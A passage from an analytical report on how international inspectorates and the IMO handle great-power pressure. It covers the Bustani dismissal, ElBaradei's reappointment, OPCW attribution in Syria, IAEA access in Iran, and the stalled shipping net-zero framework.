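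The outside support that helped spread liberal norms has also shrunk. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* describes how the United States has withdrawn from UN bodies and human rights instruments and, in 2025, dismantled its aid agency, USAID. It predicts weaker universal institutions and overlapping regional orders rather than collapse. A retreat by European donors might do regional organisations more harm, since European aid had by far the stronger link with the adoption of governance norms.

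## The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

The IAEA and the OPCW employ inspectors, so when one of their norms fails, the failure can usually be tied to a particular time and place. For example, members may dismiss a director-general who has annoyed a powerful state, or a government may turn inspectors away from a site. An annual report can show that a norm still exists on paper, but it may not show whether the norm is followed in practice.

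The two agencies check compliance with treaties that most states have joined. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks on their nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction, which OPCW inspectors verify. Neither agency can force a state to comply. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, weighed proposals to copy the IAEA for AI and pointed out that both rely on member states and the UN Security Council for enforcement.

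### Who votes and who appoints the head

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, gives every member one vote in a General Conference that meets once a year. A 35-member Board of Governors takes most of the important decisions in between. The outgoing Board gives 13 seats to the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, which in practice keeps the United States, Russia and China on the Board. The Conference elects the other 22 members. No member has a veto. The Board needs two-thirds of those voting to set the budget and a simple majority for most other questions.

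The Board also appoints the director-general for four years, with the Conference's approval. The director-general works under the Board's control but may not take instructions from any government. As InDepthNews (2019) noted, the Statute does not limit the number of terms. It has no procedure for dismissing a director-general.

The OPCW has a similar structure. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which sets the budget, elects an Executive Council of 41 states and appoints the director-general on the Council's recommendation. The director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once. The Convention, like the IAEA's Statute, has no rule on dismissing a director-general.

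The OPCW's two bodies count votes differently. On matters of substance, the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting", so abstentions are not counted. In 2002, this difference decided whether the OPCW's head kept his job.

### What inspectors may demand

IAEA inspectors get their rights mainly from the safeguards agreement that each state signs with the agency. The state must report its nuclear material, hand over the designs of its nuclear facilities and let inspectors in. The agency can then check that declared material has not gone into weapons, but it is much less able to find material that a state has kept secret.

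Two additions are meant to close that gap. An Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more information and more places, but only in states that have accepted one. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to submit the design of a new facility as soon as it decides to build. The original version required designs only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, when a plant could be nearly finished.

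The OPCW carries out routine inspections at declared sites, including commercial chemical plants. Any member may also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice to the inspected state. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request. This is one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms control treaty, but no government is known to have used it. If the inspectors found nothing, the government that made the request would be embarrassed and might soon face a request in return.

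### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since it opened in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term was due to end, the members renewed his appointment by acclamation until 12 May 2005. The United States supported the renewal, but by early 2002 it wanted him removed.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) describes the American complaints against Bustani. The OPCW was short of money and expected to carry out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. American officials blamed Bustani's management, while he blamed chronic underfunding and a budget that the United States had imposed in 2001. The officials also objected to his attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee, and accused him of threatening five states with punitive inspections after those states had complained about finances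 and verification.

Another complaint concerned Iraq, which was not then a party to the Convention. Bustani had offered OPCW inspectors to the UN agencies responsible for Iraqi weapons, despite objections from members. He also hoped to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have subjected it to OPCW inspection while Washington was considering war. Many of Bustani's defenders believe this was the real reason he was removed. The American paper against him listed the offer of inspectors as a grievance, but the dispute over money was also real, and it is unclear from the public record which mattered more.

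The United States, together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, first tried quiet diplomacy, and it also approached Brazil. On 28 February the American representative asked Bustani to resign. According to the Sun Journal, a former OPCW official recalled that when Bustani refused, the US arms control official John Bolton said something like "Now we'll do it the other way" and walked out.

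On 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes and received only 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then requested a special session of the full Conference. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records that on 22 April the Conference ended Bustani's appointment by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

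Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against the removal. Most European states supported it, though France abstained. The 48 supporters were a third of the OPCW's 145 members at the time. Under the Council's method of counting, the motion would have needed 97 votes, nearly as many as the 98 states that voted or abstained. Even under the Conference's own rule, Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against removing him.

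Money probably discouraged some of them from doing so. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the US had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. The OPCW was already cancelling inspections and could not easily lose a fifth of its income. Some poorer members could not vote because they had fallen too far behind with their own payments. Governments that supported the removal gave other reasons. Ben Bradshaw, a British minister, told the UK Parliament that Bustani had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members, and that Britain had acted in the interests of the Convention.

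The dismissal also alarmed people outside the OPCW. The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* called it the first mid-term firing of the head of a UN agency, though the OPCW is formally independent of the UN and works closely with it. Bustani had warned that heads of international organisations would come to depend on the whims of "one, or a few, major contributors to the budget".

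### A ruling that came too late

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because a director-general was not an ordinary member of staff and the Conference's decision was political. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered on 16 July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative decision, even when the reasons were political.

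The judges also ruled the dismissal unlawful. The Conference had cited only a "lack of confidence" in Bustani, which they considered extremely vague. They did not decide whether the American complaints were true. They objected that a head whom the members could dismiss at will would be vulnerable to pressure and political change, which a fixed term is supposed to prevent. They accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the charges only before the states that were about to vote on them.

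The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani the pay he would have received up to May 2005, 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked to be reinstated, and the tribunal did not reinstate him. The members had already appointed an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, by acclamation on 25 July 2002. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* presents the ruling as a landmark for the autonomy of international organisations. The ruling may have made later dismissals legally riskier, but it had little effect on a large contributor like the United States. The OPCW had to pay the damages, not the United States, and Bustani, whom Washington disliked, had been out of office for more than a year.

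### ElBaradei, Iraq and a third term

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer and diplomat, became the IAEA's director-general in December 1997. He contradicted the United States much more publicly than Bustani had. On 7 March 2003 he told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also reported that documents supposedly showing Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. His inspectors had found no evidence for the American claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium rather than to make rockets.

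Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. American-led searches afterwards found no active nuclear weapons programme, so ElBaradei had been right about the main point. His independence kept the agency from endorsing a false claim, though it could not prevent the war.

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in late 2005. The United States opposed a third, arguing that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two terms. It looked for a rival candidate, but none had come forward when nominations closed at the end of 2004. Few governments were willing to campaign openly against him. In June 2005, after ElBaradei met Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in Washington, the United States dropped its opposition. The Board reappointed him by consensus on 13 June, and the General Conference approved the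 reappointment in September. Two weeks later he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Why one survived and the other did not

Based on the formal rules, most people would have predicted the opposite result. Bustani had three years left of a fixed term, and nothing in the Convention provided for his removal. ElBaradei's term was expiring, so his opponents only had to prevent a new one. In the Board's later contested appointments, in 2009 and 2019, the winner needed two-thirds of the votes. If the same rule had applied in 2005, 12 of the 35 governors could have blocked ElBaradei. The United States had found 17 votes against Bustani in a Council of 41, but apparently could not find 12 against ElBaradei.

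Timing seems to have mattered more. The OPCW's members voted on Bustani eleven months before the Iraq war, when nobody could yet say whether inspections there would show anything useful. By the time the IAEA's members considered a third term for ElBaradei, the war had divided the Western allies and the searches in Iraq had supported his findings, so refusing him would have looked like punishment for being right.

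The accusations against the two men also differed. Washington could present Bustani's removal as the rescue of a badly run organisation, and his dispute with his deputy made this easier to believe. This gave allies who wanted to support the United States a respectable reason to do so. The case against ElBaradei rested on a convention limiting directors-general to two terms, which is not in the IAEA's Statute. The agency was not close to financial collapse, so its members had less reason to fear an American threat to withhold dues. Washington also needed the Board's cooperation over Iran's nuclear programme, which would have been harder to get during a fight over the director-general.

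Each of these explanations fits the facts, and two cases are too few to choose among them. In all of them, the outcome depended on whether the United States could find enough other states to join it. The director-general's conduct affected that, but so did events that nobody at either agency controlled. The entrepreneurial factor is therefore a fragile protection, because a director-general can defend a norm only while in office, and the members decide how long that is.

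These two cases also show a weakness in how Lenz and Schmidtke measured that factor. They used the democracy score of the head's home country, so Bustani, from democratic Brazil, should have been a stronger defender than ElBaradei, from autocratic Egypt. But ElBaradei withstood American pressure, while a coalition made up mostly of democracies removed Bustani.

### The vote to name the users of chemical weapons

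In the OPCW's next major dispute, the pressure came from Syria, which was accused of using chemical weapons, and from its main ally, Russia. OPCW investigators established that attackers had repeatedly used such weapons during Syria's civil war, but as Al-Bab (2018) explained, their rules did not allow them to identify the culprits. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW body that could. Its investigators attributed three attacks in 2014 and 2015 to Syrian government forces, and in October 2017 they held Syria responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate.

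Supporters of attribution, the naming of those responsible for an attack, responded by taking the question to the OPCW's Conference, where Russia had no veto. Eleven states requested a special session. Britain proposed that the OPCW's own secretariat identify who used chemical weapons in Syria, and 30 other states sponsored the draft.

The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records how opponents of a British draft decision tried to stop it. Nine states, including Russia, China, Iran and Syria, voted against even the agenda, which passed with 98 votes. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none received more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their draft in favour of one from Burundi. On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi withdrew its alternative. The official report does not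 list abstentions, but SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, counted 26.

Opposition extended beyond Russia's usual partners, with India, South Africa, Botswana and the Philippines also voting against. India's delegation said it aimed to strengthen the Convention, which it called one of the most successful disarmament agreements (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK*, 2018). Evidently, some states that care about a norm disliked this way of defending it, perhaps because earlier disarmament work had depended on wide agreement.

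The new powers were strong in Syria and weaker elsewhere. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires the secretariat to identify the perpetrators whenever its fact-finders conclude that a chemical weapons attack took place, or probably took place, in Syria, except in cases the joint body had already completed. Elsewhere, the director-general may help to identify the attackers if the state where the attack took place asks for help, which a government that used chemical weapons on its own population is unlikely to do.

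The Conference also gave the secretariat deadlines, which made it harder to leave the decision unused. The director-general had to report on its implementation within 30 days, and then report progress to every regular session of the Council. The OPCW's *Initial Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2018) is dated 27 July, the thirtieth day. A new director-general, Fernando Arias of Spain, had taken office two days earlier. The work continued through the handover, a time when a new power can easily be neglected.

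### What followed the 2018 vote

Russia objected to the June vote, as Newstalk's *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship* (2018) reported. At the next Conference, on 20 November, members rejected attempts by Russia, Iran, China and Syria to undo it, according to the British government's account in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 13th December 2018* (2018). The Conference also adopted the following year's budget by 99 votes to 27, which mattered almost as much because a mandate to investigate is of little use without money for investigators.

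The secretariat created an Investigation and Identification Team. In its first findings, published in April 2020, the team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had refused to cooperate or admit the team, so the investigators relied on interviews, samples, munition remnants and other evidence they could examine elsewhere. HSToday reported that the Executive Council then adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, again by vote rather than consensus. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW.

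As Wasil noted, stronger measures against Syria failed outside the OPCW, in the Security Council, where Russia could still use its veto. Six years of successful votes within the OPCW had produced findings and a suspension, but its staff gained much fuller access to Syria only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them to Damascus.

The attribution power has also done little so far to restrain Russia itself. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW had not officially investigated who was responsible. Russia had lost its seat on the Executive Council in a regular election in November 2023, which was embarrassing but left it a full member of the OPCW.

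### How Iran restricted IAEA access before the war

Iran began to limit the IAEA's work well before anyone bombed its nuclear sites. A 2015 agreement had capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent and given inspectors extensive access, in return for sanctions relief. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for most reactors and for a uranium bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions.

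In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency has since had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still visit declared facilities, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. Later in 2021 Iran withheld access to the agency's monitoring equipment. International Crisis Group reported that the director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board this was seriously damaging the agency's "continuity of knowledge".

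Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment are. Inspectors maintain it with cameras, seals and regular counts. After a long gap they cannot simply resume counting, because the state may have moved or made something in the meantime. They must try to reconstruct the missing period from documents the state itself provides.

Separately, the agency spent years asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate on these questions since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June.

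### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran took no steps to carry them out, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* recounts. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution asking for information about Iran's uranium, and the same day Iran declared that the Cairo agreement was over.

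Inspectors kept some access after the first round of attacks. Newsday reported that by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since June, except an unfinished power plant at Karun. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its work in the country. Since then inspectors have reached only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which they visited in June and September.

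The agency therefore does not know how much of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent survived the attacks, or where it is. Its staff had verified 432.9 kilograms beforehand and estimated the rest. If enriched further to about 90 per cent, the full amount would be enough for roughly ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's standard. The agency has also never learned exactly where at Isfahan Iran's newest declared enrichment plant is.

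Satellite images have given the agency some information, but they cannot show how much uranium is in a tunnel. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. In October Grossi told the Security Council that his staff had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

Iran argues that the attacks made ordinary inspections impossible. Its ambassador told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites could not be arranged. On 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not return to the sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he suspected that the inspections were meant to find out how well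 American weapons had worked.

The fear is understandable, since inspectors' reports on damaged sites could help an attacker choose its next targets. But it does not explain the restrictions Iran imposed in 2021. Nor does it easily explain why, since the attacks of February 2026, Iran has admitted inspectors only to Bushehr and not to the other facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK Government, 2026), a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, cites the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevents access even to the damaged sites. But the United States was asking Iran to respect the agency's rules after bombing facilities under the agency's safeguards, and the IAEA's General Conference has repeatedly described such attacks as a violation of international law.

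### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explained that the June 2025 finding of non-compliance needed a second resolution before it could go to the Council. The resolution's four sponsors considered the report mandatory under the Statute, and said the Board had delayed it for more than a year to give Iran another chance. In practice, a report that was supposed to be automatic was not made until a majority of the Board decided that diplomacy had failed.

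When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium and later imposed sanctions. Russia and China allowed those resolutions to pass. In 2026 both joined Iran in arguing that the referral had no legal basis, and either could veto any new measure. The Board's decision has so far not given inspectors any more access to the uranium.

It may even have made access harder to negotiate. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* quotes Iran's envoy describing the attacks of June 2025, which started a day after the Board's finding, as "solid proofs of the sponsors' hidden agenda". The timing doesn't prove that, because an air campaign of that size must have been planned long before the vote. But a government that believes a critical resolution may be followed by bombing has less reason to cooperate with the inspectors whose work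 leads to such resolutions.

By November Grossi was asking Iran for less. In a report described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, he encouraged it to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would allow inspectors to return. Gharibabadi's refusal came two days after that report became public.

### The limits of a majority

Majorities in both agencies were good at defending a rule or a mandate. Russia ended the joint investigation in Syria with its Security Council veto, but it could neither prevent nor reverse the attribution decision in the OPCW's Conference. Iran could not persuade the IAEA's Board to excuse it from its safeguards agreement, which remains legally in force. In each case the members needed only to pass a text and pay staff to act on it, and the objecting state could not block this on its own.

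The way each body treated abstentions affected the result more than the size of the winning side suggests.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast | Share of all members of the body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Council, 21 March 2002: ask Bustani to resign | 17 | 5 | 18 | 77% | 41% | Failed |
| OPCW Conference, 22 April 2002: dismiss Bustani | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | 33% | Passed |
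| OPCW Conference, 27 June 2018: name users of chemical weapons | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 42% | Passed |
| IAEA Board, 9 September 2026: report Iran | 23 | 3 | 8 | 88% | 66% | Passed |

*Percentages calculated from the totals given by the OPCW, the ILO Administrative Tribunal, SIPRI and the Arms Control Association. Votes cast exclude abstentions.*

The motion that failed against Bustani in the Council and the 2018 attribution decision had almost identical support, both as a share of votes cast and as a share of members. The outcomes differed because the Council requires two-thirds of all members, while the Conference requires two-thirds of votes cast. If the Conference had used the Council's rule, Bustani would have kept his job, but the attribution decision would have needed 129 votes out of 193 and failed by a wide margin. A founding treaty that makes every decision hard to pass would therefore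 protect the organisation's head but also prevent the organisation from repairing a damaged norm.

The tribunal's reasoning suggests a way round this problem. A treaty could keep the ordinary voting rule but allow dismissal only for serious misconduct that an independent panel has established. This would have given Bustani a hearing before he lost his post. It would not have helped ElBaradei, whose opponents could have waited for his term to end, and it would not stop a large contributor from withholding money. The IAEA's fixed terms, which can be renewed without limit, may make a director-general more cautious than a single long term would, because anyone who wants to stay must keep a majority of governments satisfied.

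Voting rules cannot get inspectors into a site that is closed to them. How much this matters depends on what the inspectors need to find out. The OPCW's team could identify Syria's air force as responsible for the chemical attacks on Ltamenah without visiting the town, because an attack leaves victims, fragments and chemical traces that people carry across borders. Uranium in a tunnel leaves hardly anything that outsiders can examine. The IAEA's Board has the votes to keep condemning Iran, but the agency's last verified figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent still dates from before the bombing began. An AI model on a developer's own computers may be just as hard to judge from outside if the developer withholds access.

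## The International Maritime Organization and its climate rules

In the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, a majority could usually defend a norm that members had already adopted. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, had a majority for a new climate rule in April 2025 but lost that majority within six months, after the United States threatened governments that supported the rule. By December 2026, members had still not adopted the rule.

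The IMO has 176 member states and makes rules on safety, security and pollution for shipping, which produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the members set a target of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. The target does not require anything of individual ships. The net-zero framework, the rule that stalled, was meant to set requirements for them.

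### A fuel standard and a charge

The fuel standard limits the greenhouse gas intensity of a ship's fuel (its emissions per unit of energy), and the limit tightens over time. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the framework sets two tiers of targets for 2028 to 2035, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed either target would have to buy "remedial units", priced according to whether it had missed one or both. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

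The rules would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which emit 85 per cent of international shipping's carbon dioxide. According to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025), they would be the first to combine mandatory emissions limits with a carbon price across a whole industry. Pacific island states regarded the rules as a compromise because they had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions.

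The framework is an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Members approve a draft, the IMO circulates it to governments, and the parties to Annex VI vote on adoption at a later meeting. The amendment takes effect 16 months after adoption unless enough states object in writing. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing counts as agreeing. Some delegations wanted explicit acceptance instead, under which the amendment would take effect only after enough governments ratified it, which could take years.

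| Step | What it requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the draft | Simple majority of members voting | Passed 63 to 16, April 2025 |
| Adjourn the adoption meeting | Simple majority of members voting | Passed 57 to 49, October 2025 |
| Adopt the amendment | Two-thirds of Annex VI parties voting | No vote held |
| Bring it into force | No objection from states with more than half of registered tonnage | Not reached |

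### How 63 votes became 49

Saudi Arabia asked for a roll-call vote on the draft in April 2025. According to the IMO's report of the meeting, 63 states voted in favour, 16 voted against and 24 abstained. Saudi Arabia then registered opposition for itself and 15 other states, mostly oil producers, including Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. RNZ (2025) reported that Fiji, Tuvalu and other island states abstained because they thought the rules were too weak. The United States had already pulled out of the talks.

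Adoption looked likely at that point. According to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*, 89 per cent of the Annex VI parties that voted in April had supported the draft. Adoption in October would require only two-thirds.

The members met from 14 to 17 October 2025. On the last day Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* describes some confusion before the IMO's legal staff advised that a procedural motion had to come first. The adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The idea of adjourning may not have been Saudi Arabia's. Herbert's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* attributes it to Singapore, while The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that the secretariat suggested the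 vote.

According to Herbert, the expected supporters that voted to adjourn or abstained included China, India, Panama, Liberia, South Korea and the Philippines. Lloyd's List reported that China voted to adjourn. Japan, which had backed the draft in April, abstained. Greece and Cyprus, two large shipowning countries, also abstained, splitting the European Union's vote. Herbert also counts Malaysia and Thailand as lost supporters, probably by mistake, since Saudi Arabia had named both among the opponents in April.

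States that voted to adjourn did not necessarily oppose the framework. But if the same 106 states had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes, 22 more than had voted to continue. The exact number needed would have differed, because only parties to Annex VI could vote on adoption. The adjournment may have saved the framework from outright defeat. Brazil's delegation, however, argued that a delay amounted to rejection because every date in the text would have to change.

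### Threats against member governments

The American campaign began publicly in August 2025, when four members of Trump's cabinet called the framework a global carbon tax on Americans and warned that they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it passed (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*). In September the State Department said it was preparing tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies. The Dutch government confirmed that American representatives had warned it directly, according to Reuters' *U.S. Threatens Nations with Tariffs Over Support for IMO Net-Zero Shipping Deal* (2025). In a further statement a week before the expected vote, the United States also threatened sanctions on officials who sponsored such policies.

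Other threats were private. Nine diplomats described them anonymously to the New York Times for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek. American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports if he voted for the framework, and warned Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from entering the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio phoned several governments to threaten financial penalties. European officials gave a similar account to E&E News for *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*, including threats that negotiators' relatives would lose their visas.

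The White House and State Department denied making personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries, and a senior State Department official said the United States had worked with Saudi Arabia. The pressure therefore came from a powerful democracy and an autocracy acting together. Washington could threaten access to its market, which most governments need, while Saudi Arabia had organised opposition inside the IMO since April and put forward the motion that stopped the vote.

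The IMO's majority rules could not protect governments from US penalties, because the United States can change its tariffs and visa policy without other countries' votes. A single country's vote is unlikely to decide the result, and the whole world shares the benefit of lower emissions, but a tariff or port fee would fall on that country alone. A government could therefore want the framework to pass and still decide that voting for it was not worth the penalty. If enough governments reason this way, a majority can disappear even though none of them has changed its mind about the rule.

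Roll-call votes make such threats easier to carry out. The IMO's rules require it to publish how each member voted, so the United States could see who had defied it. A secret ballot would hide governments' votes from the United States, but also from their own citizens.

### Other reasons for the change

It is hard to tell how many votes the threats changed. Researchers at University College London (UCL) called American and Saudi pressure central but found the full explanation "difficult to decompose", according to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*. Some delegations said they did not want to adopt a charge before the IMO had finished its guidelines for certifying fuels and rewarding cleaner ones. The missing guidelines were a real gap in the plan, but a government that had just been threatened could also have used them as an excuse.

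The shipping industry had also become less united. Most of its international associations supported the framework, largely because they preferred one global rule to many different national and regional ones. But in the weeks before the meeting, the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, called for a pause. Several leading companies, including major Greek and tanker firms, broke with their associations. These shipowners may have influenced the Greek and Cypriot abstentions as much as Washington did.

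The next meeting gives some evidence that pressure mattered. In spring 2026, UCL counted 59 states that wanted to keep the framework as the basis for further work and 51 that wanted to reopen it. According to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*, five states had switched back to supporting it and ten had moved from abstention to support, while only two had gone the other way. But the members were not taking a binding decision that week, so supporting the framework carried less risk. Some governments probably still preferred it and were waiting to see whether it was safe to say so.

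### The compromise of December 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework entirely, but by November it was prepared to discuss a replacement. Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, insisted on voluntary compliance, no IMO fund, and a single emissions target instead of two tiers (Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026)). She put the framework's cost at $53 billion to $265 billion a year, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate.

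The threats continued alongside the negotiations. MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) reported that DiBella told the Financial Times she had warned the main flag states, the countries where ships are registered, of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal. These states are particularly useful targets because written objections from states with more than half the world's tonnage can block an amendment even after adoption. Panama and Liberia, for example, have small populations but very large ship registers.

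The members had planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December, but decided at the start of that week not to. They agreed instead on a three-page outline for a new text. The outline replaces the two tiers of targets with a single one that would split into two at an unspecified later date. Under one option, based on a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, shipping companies could invest in projects that reduce emissions instead of paying into a fund. Carbon Brief pointed out that a company could profit from missing its target, because these investments could earn a return.

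The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the major disputes. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez called it "tangible progress" but told members that it was "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Talks resume in April 2027.

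The members have never voted to reject the framework, and the IMO has kept its 2050 net-zero target, but it has failed to turn that declaratory commitment into a substantive one. The outline may still produce a binding rule, and a weaker rule that the large flag states accept could cut emissions more than a stronger one that never takes effect. But the outline already gives the United States and Saudi Arabia part of what they wanted, before members have agreed how steep the new targets will be.

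### What each factor did

The IMO already regulated pollution from ships, and a clear majority accepted in April 2025 that this could include a carbon price, so its mandate was not the obstacle. The voting rules did make adoption harder, because supporters needed two-thirds to adopt the framework, while opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone it, and their motion took precedence. Requiring the same majority for a long adjournment as for the amendment itself would have forced a decision in October 2025, but supporters would still have lacked the votes to adopt the framework.

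Dominguez tried to keep the negotiations going rather than confront the United States. He told Perry (2025), in *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize — despite US threats*, that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years at the IMO, but that it was important to take American concerns into account. In December 2026 he defended the decision not to hold a vote, arguing that forcing a result through at the expense of unity would complicate the later work on guidelines and verification. He told members that the April talks would concern the new text, not the 2025 framework (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

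This was a weak defence of the framework, though perhaps a sensible way to avoid losing it in a vote. Dominguez was also in a weaker position than ElBaradei, who could answer American claims about Iraq with his inspectors' findings. The shipping dispute was mostly about who should pay, which no finding by the secretariat could settle.

The European Union helped the IMO more than any other outside body, but it also caused problems. It already charges ships for their carbon emissions, so European shipowners have good reason to want a global rule that applies to their competitors too. In October 2025, however, the EU promised only to review its own rules if the IMO adopted the framework, although many in the industry had hoped it would commit to avoiding double charges. The United States has since made that reluctance one of its main complaints. DiBella called it "particularly problematic",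 as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *IMO* (2026) reported in Greek.

The UN climate bodies could offer little protection. Their secretariat and the IMO's attend each other's meetings and exchange updates, but this doesn't help a government facing a tariff. At the November 2025 climate summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for the threats made at the IMO to be rejected. The 2026 summit, in Turkey, ended without an agreement weeks before the IMO met. Tuvalu is now considering taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

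### What defended institutions in Trump's first term

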